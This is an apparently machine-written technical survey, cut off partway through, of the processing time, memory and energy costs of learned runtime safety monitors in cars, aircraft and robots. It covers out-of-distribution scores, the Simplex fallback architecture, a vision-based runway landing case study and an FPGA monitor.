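# The computational cost of learned runtime safety monitors in autonomous systems

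## What a runtime safety monitor does and how its cost is counted

Cars, aircraft and robots increasingly depend on learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include a network that finds pedestrians in camera images and a controller that imitates recorded human driving. A runtime safety monitor is a program or circuit that observes such a system in operation and raises an alarm when safety is in doubt. Older monitors apply simple rules to sensor readings, while many newer ones learn from data themselves. A learned monitor needs processor time, memory and energy, and a vehicle's limits on weight, heat and cost restrict all three.

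For ordinary software, engineers can write down what a program must do and then test, or sometimes prove, before deployment that it does so. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains why this approach fails for learned components. People turn to learning when they cannot program a function by hand, so there is often no full specification to check against. The environment, such as a city street, is also open and keeps changing. Existing proofs that a network tolerates small changes to its input work only for networks with few neurons, or when few input dimensions vary, and a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 dimensions. Engineers cannot rely on the network's own confidence instead, because, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues,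 2025) points out, networks can be wrong with high confidence.

Run-time validation remains possible. It checks during operation whether a learned component, or the model behind it, can be trusted in the current situation. This is a much smaller task than checking every situation in advance, but the vehicle must repeat it for as long as it moves.

### The controller, the monitor and the fallback

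An alarm is useful only if something can act on it. The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which has a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a less capable but trusted fallback, and a monitor that chooses between them. The fallback may be emergency braking, a hover or a slow, simple path-follower. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture began as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the result as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller may issue any command, but its commands reach the motors only while the conditions for safety hold.

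*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime safety monitor for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The robot's control period, the time between two successive commands, is 50 milliseconds. In each period, the learned controller proposes a command. The monitor predicts where that command would take the robot, estimates how sharply the path bends there, and looks up whether the fallback controller could still recover from the predicted position and heading. If it could, the command goes through; otherwise, the fallback drives until the robot is safely back near the path. On an urban test track with a learned controller that imitated human driving, the fallback took over briefly about once per run, and over three runs the robot never strayed more than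 0.41 metres from its path.

This monitor uses a region of recoverable states that the team computed and certified beforehand, not a learned model. That is feasible for a robot whose tracking error can be described by two numbers, but harder for systems that rely on vision. Ferreira and colleagues note that for many camera-based systems nobody knows how to build a simple controller without machine learning, so designers hand control to a human driver or brake hard. The driver may react too slowly, and a sudden stop on a motorway is also dangerous.

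### Three questions for run-time validation

A monitor can check whether an input is familiar, whether an output is correct, or whether the whole system will soon violate a safety requirement. Researchers often conflate these checks, although the checks require different information and different amounts of computation.

Familiarity checks examine only the input, so they don't have to wait for the main network to run. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two kinds. The first checks whether operating conditions, such as an aircraft's position and attitude, are within the range the designers specified, and simple rules are usually enough. The second uses statistics from the training data to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike that data. For images, the method can be as simple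 as measuring brightness or as complex as running a second neural network.

Ideally, a runtime monitor would detect whether the network's output is correct. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a perfect monitor as one that returns 0 when the network's output f(x) for an input x equals the true answer Ω(x), and 1 when they differ. People can label test images by hand before deployment, but Ω(x) is not available on the road, and a car with a reliable source of true answers would not need the network. Dario and colleagues therefore call the set of inputs that a model handles correctly "purely theoretical". A test set gives an average error rate, but it does not show which images the network gets wrong during driving. When the output is a number, such as a steering angle, someone must also decide how large a deviation counts as an error.

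So monitors of correctness rely on indirect signs of error. They compare values inside the network with those that accompanied correct answers in training, look for objects that flicker in and out of a video, or compare the camera's result with a laser scanner's. Another common sign is disagreement, which an ensemble detects by running several networks on the same input. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar signal from a single network by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. Each run of a network on one input is a forward pass, in which the input's numbers go through the network layer by layer, and each layer combines them with stored weights, to produce an output. Any of these methods can miss an error. For example, the networks in an ensemble can agree on the same wrong answer.

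Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the familiarity of an input should not stand in for the correctness of the network's output. Networks fail on some familiar inputs and succeed on some strange ones. Their experiments on popular datasets showed that very good detection of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

Even a perfect check of correctness would not answer the third question, because mistaking a tree for a street lamp may have no effect on safety, while missing a pedestrian may kill someone. A learned risk assessment estimates from data how likely the whole system is to violate a safety requirement. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drone that must stay out of no-fly zones but can estimate its position only roughly, from acceleration readings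 and photographs of the ground.

The usual mathematical tool for such cases is a hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves at random among states that can be observed only through noisy data. For the drone, the states could be squares on a map. The monitor holds a probability for each square. At every time step, it spreads these probabilities according to how the drone tends to move, then raises them for squares that fit the latest photograph and lowers them for the rest. To look ahead, it repeats the spreading step without new photographs, up to some horizon, and tracks how much probability moves into forbidden squares. Duracz and colleagues let the monitor respond by continuing, calling for a course correction, or using energy to collect more data, such as a satellite position fix. They warn that the run-time overhead "may be considerable".

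### From a fixed rule to a learned estimate

Some monitors require almost no computation. One example is a rule that compares a car's stopping distance with the distance to the nearest object on the radar. At speed v and braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is v²/(2a). With a = 7.5 metres per second squared, which *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) uses as the maximum deceleration, a car at 20 metres per second needs 26.7 metres to stop. The check takes a few arithmetic operations and one comparison, and it requires no training or stored history.

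The rule is weak because it leaves out relevant information. Ferreira and colleagues discuss an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but slow down only slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple distance sensor cannot tell the two apart, and a car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. Telling them apart takes a learned component, whose errors the monitor then has to handle.

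A learned estimate adds a model, which the computer must store and evaluate. It also needs inputs, which can take far more computation than the estimate itself. For *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for robot arms, computing the features took 182.73 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU (a graphics processor, the usual hardware for neural networks), while turning them into a failure score with the smallest detector took 0.08 milliseconds. A detector that reuses features the robot's main network has already computed only has to compute the score. Some uncertainty estimates also need several forward passes. *GraphPerf-RT* (2025) reports figures for a small network that predicts how long programs will run on embedded computers. An ensemble needed 5 times the latency and memory of a single forward pass, and Monte Carlo dropout needed 20 times the latency. A single pass took 2.1 milliseconds,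 so the ensemble would take roughly 10 milliseconds and Monte Carlo dropout roughly 42, which is most of the delivery robot's 50-millisecond control period.

### Measures of cost

Latency is the time from receiving an observation to returning a verdict. Average latency is easy to measure but is a poor guide to safety, because one late verdict at the wrong moment can cause an accident. Engineers therefore also report a high percentile, the longest observed time, or the worst-case execution time, which is an upper bound that covers every possible variation. The longest observed time is easy to confuse with the worst-case execution time. Jäger and colleagues timed their monitor over 81,749 decisions and found an average of 0.0281 milliseconds and a maximum of 4.13 milliseconds, about 147 times as long. But at one decision every 50 milliseconds, the test covered only 68 minutes of driving, and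 a later decision could have been slower. The team calls for a formal timing analysis.

Memory matters because the monitor shares the vehicle's computer with other software. Energy matters most for drones and small robots, where each extra computation or sensor reading shortens the mission. A useful report gives several of these figures together. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) does so for a learned train-door monitor with about 560,000 parameters. On an embedded Jetson computer, the monitor checked each opening and closing cycle in 4.98 milliseconds on average, 6.52 at the 95th percentile and 8.92 at most, and used less than 34 megabytes of graphics memory.

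Timing a single verdict misses two other costs, detection delay and design-time cost. Detection delay is the time from the start of a problem to the alarm, including the wait for enough observations. A monitor that needs ten camera frames to detect a problem can process each frame very quickly and still raise the alarm late. Design-time cost is the computation and data used for simulation, training, calibration or proof before deployment. The delivery robot's monitor is so quick partly because Jäger and colleagues did the heavy computation beforehand. Certifying one configuration of the fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and they examined 24 configurations, which would take about 40 hours at that rate.

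A measured running time applies only to the machine and problem size tested. Computer scientists use growth notation to describe how running time increases with problem size, n. O(n) means that, for large n, the running time is at most a constant multiple of n. Four growth rates are enough to describe most monitors.

| Growth | Example | Smaller case | Size doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, O(1) | Comparing stopping distance with radar distance | A few operations | The same few operations |
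| Linear, O(n) | An ensemble of n equally large networks | 5 forward passes | 10 forward passes |
| Polynomial, here O(n²) | One time step of a hidden Markov model in which any of n states can follow any other | 100 states: 10,000 multiplications | 200 states: 40,000 multiplications |
| Exponential, here O(10^d) | Dividing each of d quantities, such as position and speed, into 10 intervals and counting the combinations | 3 quantities: 1,000 states | 6 quantities: 1,000,000 states |

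The last two rows often occur together. A hidden Markov model seems to need little computation when measured by its number of states, but that number may grow exponentially with the number of physical quantities in the model. A million states would need 10^12 multiplications per step if any state could follow any other. Real models avoid much of this because most transitions are impossible. Growth notation can also hide a long running time. A forward pass through a network of fixed size takes constant time, but in *Foresight* that time was 183 milliseconds.

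### The time budget

Whether a given latency is acceptable depends on how soon harm could follow. The condition is

detection delay + computation + time for the fallback to act < time to the hazard.

The detection delay here ends when the monitor receives the observation that triggers the alarm, so that the last computation is not counted twice. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, defines a similar limit called the fault tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and a safety mechanism must detect the fault and react within it. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) observes that engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but that current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore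 often the least certain part.

Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and its learned perception system misses a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead. Full braking takes 26.7 metres, so it must begin within the next 13.3 metres, which the car covers in 0.67 seconds. If the monitor receives ten frames per second and needs five of them before it can raise an alarm, the wait can take 0.5 seconds, which leaves about 170 milliseconds for computation and brake response. A monitor that computes for 100 milliseconds stops the car in time if the brakes respond within the remaining 70, but one that computes for 200 milliseconds is too slow. Needing three frames instead of five would save 200 milliseconds, more than any speed-up of the 100-millisecond computation could.

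Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023) measured such limits in *COLA*, a study of computing delays in self-driving cars. In four traffic scenarios, they increased the delay in the car's commands until it crashed. When the car followed another at 20 kilometres per hour with a 10-metre gap, it could tolerate a delay of 622 milliseconds. When something emerged from behind an obstruction 3.9 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 kilometres per hour, the limit was 160 milliseconds. The researchers also split reaction time into the wait for the next sensor frame, the computation, and stalls in which a frame waits for earlier work to finish. The common measure of end-to-end latency omits the sensor wait. *Zhuyi* (2022), a method for working out how fast a car must process its camera images, also includes the number of frames that the perception system needs to confirm an obstacle.

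In some systems the fallback takes up nearly the whole time budget. In an idealised simulation, the delivery robot stayed safe when its monitor looked one control period ahead. On the real robot, this gave far too little warning, and the robot strayed as much as 11 metres from its path in circular driving tests. With 10 periods, it still crossed the 1-metre limit three times, all in the set-up that switched between two fallbacks. With 15 periods, or 0.75 seconds, it stayed within 0.69 metres of its path. The computation took a small fraction of a millisecond on average, but the robot needed most of a second of warning because the model left out wheel slip and motor lag.

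### Sharing a processor

The monitor usually runs on the same processor as the vehicle's main controller, rather than on a separate computer. Its operation count is then a poor measure of how much it affects the rest of the system. A monitor can return verdicts promptly and still slow the controller down, and timing the monitor alone does not show this delay.

Much of the slowdown when two networks share a GPU comes from competition for memory bandwidth, which occurs even when there are enough arithmetic units for both. *PairSight* (2026) studied such pairs and found large slowdowns for operations that move a lot of data and have little other work to do while they wait for it. A predictor that used both properties estimated the latency of the more urgent task with a mean error of 4.3%, compared with 19.0% for a simple rule based on intensity.

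One remedy is to divide the GPU. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares ways to do this. Large data-centre GPUs can be split in hardware, including their memory. The small Jetson boards common in robots offer only a software method, which reserves arithmetic units but leaves memory shared. The Jetson Orin Nano has eight such units and the smallest reservation is four, so it has room for only the main network and one monitor. Light sharing can be harmless even without a partition. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found that processes spent negligible time blocked when only one or two were running.

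The CPU that issues work to the GPU can also cause delays. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) describes a test in which background jobs ran on the CPU, much as logging and health checks would in a real vehicle. Response times were occasionally very long, even when the process controlling the network had a core to itself. These delays disappeared when the GPU ran the loop on its own.

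All this widens the gap between typical and worst-case execution time. The gap matters even when nothing goes wrong because, as *Efficient Schedulability Test for Dynamic-Priority Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Systems* (2020) explains, a scheduler that must guarantee deadlines sets aside the worst-case time for every job. It would have to reserve at least 4.13 milliseconds in each period for the delivery robot's monitor, which normally takes 0.03. In *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components*, Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues propose a way round this for learned components, which is to treat safety as a hard constraint and optimise performance within it.

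Liu and colleagues found that the longest latency of a self-driving car's planning module was ten times its shortest, and that delay through the whole system rose with the number of vehicles nearby. The main software therefore needs the most processor time in dense traffic, when a monitor is also likely to have the least time to raise an alarm.

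## Vision-based landing: checking a neural network one image at a time

Software can estimate a landing aircraft's position from a single photograph. It finds the runway in the image, then uses geometry and the runway's real dimensions to calculate the position. Finding the runway requires a learned component. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues used this task to compare three classes of runtime safety monitor on the same network and images. Each monitor checks one image at a time, so it needs no stored history and doesn't have to wait for further frames.

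The network is YOLOv5-n, a small object detector that draws a box around the runway in one forward pass. Its training images come from LARD, a public collection of runway pictures made with Google Earth Studio. The team specified that the network should work in clear daylight, when the runway is fully visible and has standard markings, and the aircraft is inside a "landing cone". The cone runs from 3 nautical miles to 0.08 nautical miles before the runway and limits the aircraft's approach angles, roll, pitch and yaw. The team kept only the 7,868 of LARD's 12,212 training images that lay inside the cone. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second crosses the cone in about 77 seconds. At 30 images per second, a monitor would check about 2,300 images in that time, with 33 milliseconds for each.

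### Three monitors in series

The operating-conditions monitor takes the aircraft's position and attitude from sensors such as satellite navigation, not from the image. It checks these six values against the limits of the landing cone, which takes twelve comparisons.

The image-statistics monitor looks for out-of-distribution inputs. It computes the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in each image. The team fitted a curve to each property over the training images and marked off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor raises an alarm if any property of an image falls in those extremes. The amount of computation grows with the number of pixels. LARD's original images have about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, so even a few operations per pixel come to tens of millions per image, unless the software shrinks the image first.

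The box monitor checks the network's internal values, so it runs after the network. The team recorded the values in the last layer before the output for training images in which the network had found the runway correctly. They grouped these records and stored the smallest and largest value of each feature in each group, so each group defines a box in feature space. A detection whose values fall outside all the boxes triggers an alarm. With k boxes and d features, the check takes at most 2kd comparisons and no multiplications.

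The monitors run in this order, so the system skips the forward pass if either of the first two raises an alarm. This reduces average computation and energy use, but not the time that a scheduler must reserve, because an image that passes the early checks still has to go through every monitor and the forward pass.

### Errors caught and good images lost

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways outside the training set. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. A missed runway or an extra box made the whole image an error. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all test images.

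| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Box monitor | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

The three monitors mostly catch different errors, and together they catch nearly half. But they also needlessly reject 31.1% of all images. The network is wrong on 17.7% of the remaining images, only slightly below the 20.2% without any monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system would be available too rarely for safety-critical use.

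They then added brightness, fog, noise and two types of blur to the test images, each at three strengths. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image-statistics monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, while the box monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images. The team's explanation is that a monitor tied to the network's internal values is more sensitive to whatever disturbs the network.

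The study gives no running times, although the team chose a small single-pass detector with real-time use in mind. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough guide, using networks also trained on LARD that locate the four corners of the runway and estimate the uncertainty of each. They process 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop, or one every 17 to 33 milliseconds, provided that a separate step has already cropped the image to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway.

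Their monitor adapts a check from satellite navigation. Four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the coordinates must be consistent with each other. The monitor finds the position that fits them best, works out where the corners should appear, and raises an alarm if the remaining differences are too large for the predicted uncertainty. When Valentin and colleagues simulated a 184-metre error in the far end of the runway, the faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones. The check only solves a small fitting problem and needs no second network. It fails if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated, because a wrong position can then fit them all.

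### Scores for a single image and what they cost

Most vision tasks have no such geometry to exploit, so monitors use general-purpose scores. A score is one number per image, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold engineers chose using earlier data. Most of these scores come from work on classifiers, which assign an image to one of C classes. A classifier network first turns the image into a list of features, here 512 numbers written h. Its last layer then turns h into one output z for each class.

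The cheapest scores use only these outputs. The softmax function converts them into confidences that add up to 1, and the score is the largest:

confidence = max over c of exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)).

Besides often being too high, this score does not reflect the overall size of the outputs. Outputs of 10 and 8 give a confidence of 88%, and so do outputs of 2 and 0. The energy score keeps the size:

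energy = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)).

The energy is −10.1 in the first case and −2.1 in the second, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Computing either score takes C exponentials and a few other operations. ODIN, another output-based method, needs more computation because it slightly alters the image before scoring it. According to *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), this requires another forward pass and a full backward pass, and backward passes are normally run only in training.

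Another family measures how far the features lie from the average of each class in the training data. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

D_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average for class c and the matrix Σ describes how features vary together. A deviation counts for less in a direction in which ordinary images also vary a lot. With 512 features, multiplying by the 512 by 512 matrix takes 262,144 multiply-adds, about 0.26 million. Repeating this for 1,000 classes would take 262 million. If all classes share one matrix, though, the monitor can transform the features once and then compare them with 1,000 stored averages at 512 multiply-adds each, for a total of about 0.77 million.

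Class averages are a crude summary when a class contains very different images. A nearest-neighbour score keeps the training examples themselves and measures the distance to the k-th closest:

d_k = ‖h − h_(k)‖.

With 50,000 stored examples of 512 features each, a full search takes 50,000 × 512 = 25.6 million multiply-adds, about 100 times as many as one Mahalanobis distance. The examples occupy 102 megabytes at four bytes per number. Memory traffic may matter more than arithmetic, because the computer reads every stored number for each new image and uses it in only one multiply-add. At 30 images per second, it reads about 3 gigabytes per second, which competes with the main network's memory traffic if the search and the network share a GPU.

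How much computation such a search adds, relative to the main network, depends on that network and the size of the training set. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the figures in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* imply about 4.1 billion multiply-adds per forward pass, so the search above would add 0.6%. But the nearest-neighbour method in that comparison stored 2,048 features for each of the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet, a standard image collection. It added computation equal to 64% of a forward pass and took up 10.5 gigabytes. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) found that nearest-neighbour scoring took 4% to 26% longer than energy scoring, with the largest increases for small, fast networks. Storing only a sample of the training data reduces the search computation and storage in proportion.

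A reconstruction monitor uses a separate network, an autoencoder, which compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds it. If E is the compressing half and D the rebuilding half, the score is

r = ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

An autoencoder trained on runway images should reconstruct them well and other images badly. Computing the score takes a forward pass of the second network, plus one subtraction and one squaring for each pixel value. The monitor can run before the main network or alongside it. However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same images need not learn the same features, so the autoencoder may reconstruct an image well when the main network fails on it, or the reverse.

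Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout measure disagreement among T forward passes. If pass t gives class probabilities p_t, with average p̄, a common score is

disagreement = H(p̄) − (H(p_1) + … + H(p_T)) / T,

where H is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. Suppose that two networks each give a runway a 50% probability. They are unsure but agree, and the score is 0. If one says 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but the score is as high as it can be for two classes. Confidence in the averaged output would not distinguish these cases.

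For ResNet-50, an ensemble of five takes about 20 billion multiply-adds, 800 times as many as the nearest-neighbour search. In a test on text classifiers, *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) measured 21.12 seconds per batch of test data for Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, 5.78 seconds for Mahalanobis scoring and 1.60 seconds for softmax scores. The passes took almost all of the dropout time, and the choice of disagreement formula hardly affected it. If the random switching affects only the last few layers, the computer can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the rest, which can save most of the computation.

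| Score | Computation beyond one pass of the main network | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or energy, 10 classes | About 10 exponentials | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance, 512 features | 0.26 million multiply-adds, plus 512 per class | About 1 megabyte |
| Nearest neighbour, 50,000 examples | 25.6 million multiply-adds | 102 megabytes |
| Reconstruction | One pass of a second network | The second network |
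| Ensemble of five | Four more passes | Four more networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 passes | Up to 19 more passes | Almost none |

More computation doesn't guarantee better detection. Ferreira and colleagues write that uncertainty estimation methods with provable accuracy are too slow for real-time use, while approximate methods are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

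### Training a second model to predict errors

None of these scores is trained on the main network's mistakes. Engineers can collect examples of those mistakes from labelled test images and train a monitor on them. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-step method for doing this and tests it on a network that reads speed-limit signs.

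They began by listing conditions that might cause errors and finding a formula to imitate each. For haze, every pixel x becomes (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the haze colour and ε the strength. They applied five levels of haze and five of blur, in all 25 combinations, to 4,110 photographs, which gave 102,750 images. Then they measured the sign reader's accuracy on each combination and used it to assign one of three labels to all the images in that combination. Accuracy of at least 70% meant normal driving, 40% to 70% meant a lower top speed, and anything less meant stopping or handing over to a person. They then trained a second network to predict the label from the image alone, and tested it. On the road, this network takes one forward pass and doesn't require the correct sign labels.

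The monitor chose the correct label for 92% of test images, but always answering "normal" would have scored 60%, because 15 of the 25 combinations of haze and blur had that label. The team also shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so different versions of the same photograph could appear in both, which may have raised the score. Dario and colleagues avoided this problem in the landing study by keeping all images of a runway on one side of the split. Each label describes a whole combination of haze and blur, so the monitor predicts whether conditions are bad, not whether the network has misread a particular sign.

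Most of the method's computation happens at design time. The number of images is n × ρ^f, where n is the number of photographs, f is the number of factors and ρ is the number of levels per factor. Adding two factors, such as noise and glare, would raise it from 102,750 to about 2.6 million, and a total of six factors would require 64 million. The extra images would not affect the finished monitor's latency unless learning the additional conditions required a larger network.

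Newer work labels each image separately. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran the object detector YOLOv8 on 64,115 photographs containing people and marked an image as unsafe if the detector missed anyone. Their monitor also runs DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. It converts the internal features of YOLOv8 and the output of DINO into two vectors of 64 numbers each. Training moves the vectors closer together for safe images and farther apart for unsafe ones. At run time, a large angle between them triggers an alarm.

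The usual measure of such a monitor is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct result. Guessing gives 50%. On ordinary photographs, the monitor of Zimmermann and colleagues reached 92.9%, while three out-of-distribution scores, including nearest neighbours, reached 52.5% to 54.3%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. Part of the monitor's advantage over the out-of-distribution scores comes from using labels, which those scores did not use. A simpler predictor that used the same labels but only DINO's output had an AUROC of 69.1%, so comparing the two networks seems to help.

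The added part has 2.6 million parameters, but DINO has 86 million and must process every image the monitor checks. The team did not measure latency, but they expect the two large networks to account for nearly all of it. They suggest checking only every few frames, which would reduce the average computation per frame but make detection slower.

### Using the network's internal activations

A monitor can avoid a second large network by using activations, the values that the main network already computes in its inner layers. Networks produce a great many activations, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that processing them can be too slow for some real-time systems. The speed depends largely on how much of the work designers can do before deployment. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes a method that analyses the layers and groups the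 training data once, in advance, leaving only small matrix multiplications and comparisons for run time. A rival method that needs a backward pass for every image required far more computation.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) treats the activations as signals, much as an engineer would treat a sound recording. The monitor takes activations from five points in a ResNet-50 that classifies CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At each point, it reduces them to 112 numbers, of which 64 describe their frequencies, 32 describe patterns at several scales, and 16 are simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network then processes the five lists in sequence and estimates the probability of an error.

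The monitor takes 15 milliseconds per image, of which 13 go to computing the 112 numbers at each point and 2 to running the recurrent network and its final layers. Both steps are part of monitoring, and at 30 images per second they would take nearly half the time available for each image. Quoting only the 2 milliseconds, or only the 5.2 megabytes of monitor parameters, would greatly understate the computing resources the method needs.

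Detection varied widely between training runs. Arunan J trained the monitor from three random starting points and obtained AUROCs of 90.9%, 96.2% and 50.0%, the last no better than guessing, so the average of 79.0% isn't representative of any run. Removing the frequency features from the 90.9% version raised its AUROC to 95.8%. The training lengths differed, which weakens the comparison, but the result still casts doubt on the idea behind the method and on whether all 13 milliseconds are necessary. The other scores tested, including confidence and a small ensemble, reached only 33% to 56%. That is surprisingly low, since a classifier is usually less confident when it is wrong, and may point to something unusual in the set-up. Training and evaluation also used errors from the same validation set, which could inflate the new monitor's results.

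### TERMon: a decision in two clock cycles

In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) move the final decision from software to hardware. Their monitor is a circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, beside an ordinary processor that runs a small CIFAR-10 classifier. The monitor uses only eight numbers per image. Two describe the input (its mean and standard deviation), three describe activations inside the network, and three describe the output (the confidence, the lead over the second choice, and the entropy).

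Using 50,000 ordinary images, the team recorded the normal range of each number for each predicted class. They set the ranges so that about 1% of ordinary images would trigger an alarm. The circuit uses pattern matching to check whether all eight numbers lie within the ranges for the predicted class. It compares each number with 20 thresholds, the upper and lower limits for ten classes, and writes a 1 for each threshold the number exceeds and a 0 for the rest, which gives 160 bits in total. The stored pattern for each class requires some bits to be 1 and some to be 0, and allows the others to be either, which is why the design is called ternary. The circuit compares the 160 bits with all ten patterns at once.

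The verdict takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at the circuit's top speed, and the estimated power is 151 milliwatts. All the thresholds and patterns fit into 720 bytes. Since the circuit does not share a processor with other software, its decision time stays the same however busy the vehicle's computer is. But in the prototype, the ordinary processor must first compute the eight numbers, and the published latency leaves this step out. The spectral monitor has a similar gap, between 2 and 15 milliseconds, but here the longer figure is missing. Computing the numbers mostly takes running sums, counts and maxima, so Sateesan and Dushku propose moving this step into hardware too.

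TERMon works best against damage to the network itself. The team made 18 damaged versions of the classifier by flipping random bits in its stored weights, as a memory fault might. Eight were as accurate as the original, and TERMon raised alarms on 1.0% to 1.1% of their images, about its normal false-alarm rate. The other ten lost at least 49.6 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon raised alarms on 66.5% to 100% of their images. A check that compared the weights with a stored copy would have raised an alarm for the harmless damage too. The 18 versions come from only three random sequences of bit flips, so the effective sample is smaller than 18.

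Unfamiliar images were much harder to detect. When the classifier received photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, TERMon flagged 13.6% of them. A Mahalanobis distance on the same eight values flagged 4.9%, and using 232 values raised this only to 5.4%. The limit was therefore the features, which did not separate the two groups well enough at a 1% false-alarm rate, rather than the simple range check. The output's entropy detected only 2.8% of the house numbers at that false-alarm rate despite an AUROC of 83.6%, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that produce far too many false alarms for a vehicle.

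### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The landing results support the objection by Guérin and colleagues that a monitor should not treat an input's familiarity as evidence that the network's output is correct. Among the ordinary test images that the image-statistics monitor rejected, the network was wrong on 21%, compared with 20.2% if images had been rejected at random. For the box monitor, which uses the network's own values, the figure was 38%. Similarly, on the photographs of people, out-of-distribution scores were only slightly better than guessing at predicting which images YOLOv8 would fail on.

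However, these tests used mostly familiar images, whereas familiarity checks are a precaution against conditions that nobody tested. An error predictor learns from past errors and may itself fail when conditions change. The box monitor failed this way under heavy noise, while the crude image statistics caught everything. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested their monitor on sketches, paintings, tattoos and bad weather. Its AUROC fell from 92.9% to 80.3%, while that of the nearest-neighbour score rose from 54.3% to 68.9%. The learned predictor's lead shrank from 39 percentage points to 11.

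Rejecting an image can also be right even when the network's answer is correct. In the thickest simulated fog, the landing network still succeeded on 71% of images, while the image-statistics monitor rejected 95% of all images. Most of those rejections were false alarms when counted image by image. But Dario and colleagues had specified clear weather, so nobody had shown that the network was safe in fog, and a designer could reasonably want the system to switch off there.

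This defence works only if the monitor detects the unfamiliar condition. With frosted-glass blur of medium strength, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the image-statistics monitor caught the error on only 6.0% of images, presumably because the blur left its four properties largely within their normal ranges. The evidence therefore favours using a learned error predictor where labelled errors exist, together with a familiarity check for conditions outside the predictor's training data. The familiarity check can need little computation, but its false alarms can disrupt a landing. An isolated false alarm loses the aircraft a thirtieth of a second, and a monitor that combines evidence from several frames can ignore it. In steady fog, the alarms would continue, and the pilot or another navigation system would have to take over.

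## Emergency braking and traffic prediction: detecting a shift across many frames

A check that wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary images may be good enough for single photographs, but with a camera running at 20 images per second it would raise about 12 false alarms a minute. Monitors for moving vehicles therefore combine evidence from many frames. An early example for neural networks is *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020), which tested two monitors on a simulated emergency brake.

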